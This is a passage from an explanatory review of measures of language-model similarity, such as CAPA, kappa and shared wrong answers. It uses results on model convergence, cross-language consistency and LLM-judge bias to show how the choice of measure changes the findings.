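| 10% | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0 |

(The accuracy, error consistency and matching wrong answers assume that each model picks at random when all options are equally likely. Discrete CAPA would equal CAPA on average.)

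This example reproduces the published pattern, in which three measures rise while the divergence stays flat. The rise in CAPA is still informative for someone who samples answers from both models, because sampling exposes errors when a model is guessing but not when it is confident and correct. However, the rise doesn't mean that the stronger models are more alike than the weaker ones.

The fifth column offers a way to test this explanation. If less guessing were the whole story, the rate of matching wrong answers would stay at one in nine. Kim and colleagues measured this rate without using probabilities and found that it rises with accuracy. Their regressions predict these rates for two models from different companies, with the models' other characteristics held fixed:

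| Accuracy of both models | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 52% | 39% |
| Average | 60% | 40% |
| One standard deviation above average | 74% | 45% |

So the capability trend probably includes some real convergence on the same mistakes, but the increase is much smaller on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the source of the 130 models. There, sharing a base architecture raised the rate by 7.6 points and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6, each more than the difference between the lowest and highest rows. Faulty questions can also raise the rate among strong models, because they account for a larger share of those models' remaining errors.

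Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on a task without answer options. They had twenty models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Goel and colleagues argue that question difficulty does not explain their trend. They sorted the questions by how many models answered them correctly and found similar CAPA scores at every difficulty level, with a slight rise for the hardest. But they averaged these scores over all five ability groups, so the check does not test whether stronger models are more similar than weaker ones on equally hard questions.

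Newer models also agree with each other more on a task that has no correct answers. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the passages that models and human readers mark in a text. Agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. The models' agreement with readers grew almost as fast but stopped at the level of agreement between two readers.

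### One model in twenty languages

Mishra and colleagues gave eight Gemma and Qwen models the same 13,844 questions in 20 languages. They used CAPA to compare each model's answers across languages and different models' answers in the same language. Larger and more accurate models were more consistent across languages. All eight models were more similar to themselves in another language than to other models in the same language.

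The correlation between a model's accuracy and its consistency across languages was 0.79 when consistency was measured with CAPA and 0.97 when it was measured with Cohen's kappa on top-1 answers. Kappa does not correct for accuracy, so it was bound to follow accuracy closely. With only eight models, the 95% interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.2 to 0.96, so the strength of the correlation is uncertain.

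The paper's test statistics also show how clearly each measure separates the two kinds of comparison. These are the chances that a randomly chosen score between two languages is higher than a randomly chosen score between two models:

| Model | CAPA | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 99.7% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 78% |
| Gemma 7B | 91% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 86% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 77% | 55% |
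| Qwen3 4B | 69% | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3 14B | 72% | 72% |

Each figure is above 50%, so the direction of the finding is the same for every model. But for Qwen3 1.7B, the difference measured with kappa is small and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The published p-values are also too small. They match a test on 380 language pairs, but 20 languages form only 190 pairs, so the test seems to count each pair twice.

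Two differences between the measures could explain why the choice matters so much for Qwen3 1.7B. Kappa gives higher scores to accurate pairs, which favours comparisons between a small model and more accurate models. Kappa also removes agreement that comes from a preference for certain answer letters, while CAPA does not. A small model that often answers A in every language would therefore look consistent under CAPA even if it did not know the same facts in each language.

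Mishra and colleagues also constructed an example in which probabilities change the result completely. It is the earlier three-item case in which the models share every top answer but disagree about the second most likely one. Cohen's kappa on the top-1 answers is 1 and expected agreement is 0.295, but CAPA is −0.128. The arithmetic is correct if all the top answers, to which both models give 0.50, are right:

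chance agreement = 0.50 × 0.50 + (0.50 × 0.50) / 2 = 0.375

CAPA = (0.295 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = −0.128

The result is more extreme than it looks, because an exact copy of either model would score only 0.128 with the original. CAPA can therefore range only from −0.128 to 0.128 for two models with these probabilities. The score also depends on the answer key. If the correct option were always the one the first model gives a probability of 0.45, CAPA would be 0.02. For software that always returns the top answer, the two models are interchangeable on these questions, so the kappa of 1 is more useful.

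### Rankings of pairs and levels of scores

The broadest comparison of measures on recent models comes from Tieman and Markou, whose 38 models include GPT-5.6. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated CAPA from all five sampled answers per question and again from each model's most common answer. They also compared CAPA with CWA, their measure of shared wrong answers. The rank correlations over all pairs of models were:

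| Measures compared | Lowest benchmark | Highest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| CAPA from all samples and from the most common answer | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| CAPA and CWA, before chance correction | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| CAPA and CWA, after chance correction | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Chance correction mattered more than the distribution of answers. Before correction, CAPA's agreement includes the questions that both models get right, which CWA leaves out, so the two measures can rank pairs of models very differently. Correction made the rankings more alike on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, where most models fail most questions and the correlation between the rankings fell from 0.96 to 0.93.

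Two measures with a high rank correlation can still disagree about particular pairs of models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, measures with a rank correlation of 0.90 put two pairs in opposite orders in about 14% of comparisons, and measures with a rank correlation of 0.99 do so in about 4%. The two versions of CAPA also look more alike because they use the same five answers and so share the same sampling noise. Because Tieman and Markou sampled answers, their result does not show whether CAPA computed from the probabilities of answer letters would give the same ranking.

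Similarity rankings are most likely to stay the same under a different measure when both measures correct for accuracy and all the models are about equally confident. They are most likely to change when a study mixes base and instruction-tuned models, which differ in confidence, or compares pairs that are almost equally similar. A developer who wants to avoid the most similar judges on a list of instruction-tuned models can therefore use discrete CAPA, which needs only one answer per question.

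The level of a score is much less stable, because it depends on the chance baseline and the models' confidence. A rule such as "never combine two judges whose CAPA is above 0.3" therefore has no fixed meaning across measures, benchmarks or sampling methods.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe found the same in their study of marked passages. They first compared the models' strongest choices with random samples of everything the readers had marked. When they sampled the models' passages the same way, models still agreed with one another more than readers did, but the gap halved, to 0.082.

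Correcting a measure can also reverse a finding. Tieman and Markou measured how differently two models write by testing how well their replies compress together. With ability held fixed, pairs that were further apart shared slightly more wrong answers (an average correlation of +0.10). After they removed the part of the distance that the replies' length and mix of characters would predict, more distant pairs shared fewer wrong answers (−0.15).

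Diverse panels of five models, chosen with the corrected measure, gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority voting, compared with 12.7 for panels of equal ability. Choosing panels whose replies differed most in meaning removed fewer errors.

### Similarity as a cause

The correlations don't show that making two models less similar would improve judging or training. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a direct test would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

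The confidence part of a CAPA score can change without changing a judge's marks. Raising the temperature used to calculate a model's answer probabilities moves its CAPA with every judge towards 0. If the model always gives its top answer, its written answers stay the same, and so do the judges' marks. In that case, the confidence part of CAPA cannot explain why a judge marks too generously. Shared mistakes could, because a judge is likely to accept another model's wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

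Similarity in style could produce the same correlation. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes and also write in the same way, and a judge might respond only to the writing. The rewriting experiment on self-preference changed the style of the answers but not their content. Style probably caused the part of the preference that disappeared after the rewriting. The rest could come from content, style that survived the rewriting, or real differences in quality.

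Data like those of Goel and colleagues could be used to test the role of shared mistakes more directly. A researcher could take two wrong answers to the same question, one that matches the judge's own multiple-choice answer and one that doesn't, and compare how often the judge accepts each. Neither difficulty nor accuracy could explain a difference, because the question is the same and both answers are wrong. Rewriting both answers in one style beforehand would remove most of the effect of style. The test would need only the judge's top-1 answers, but adding its probabilities would show whether it is more lenient towards mistakes it makes with more confidence.
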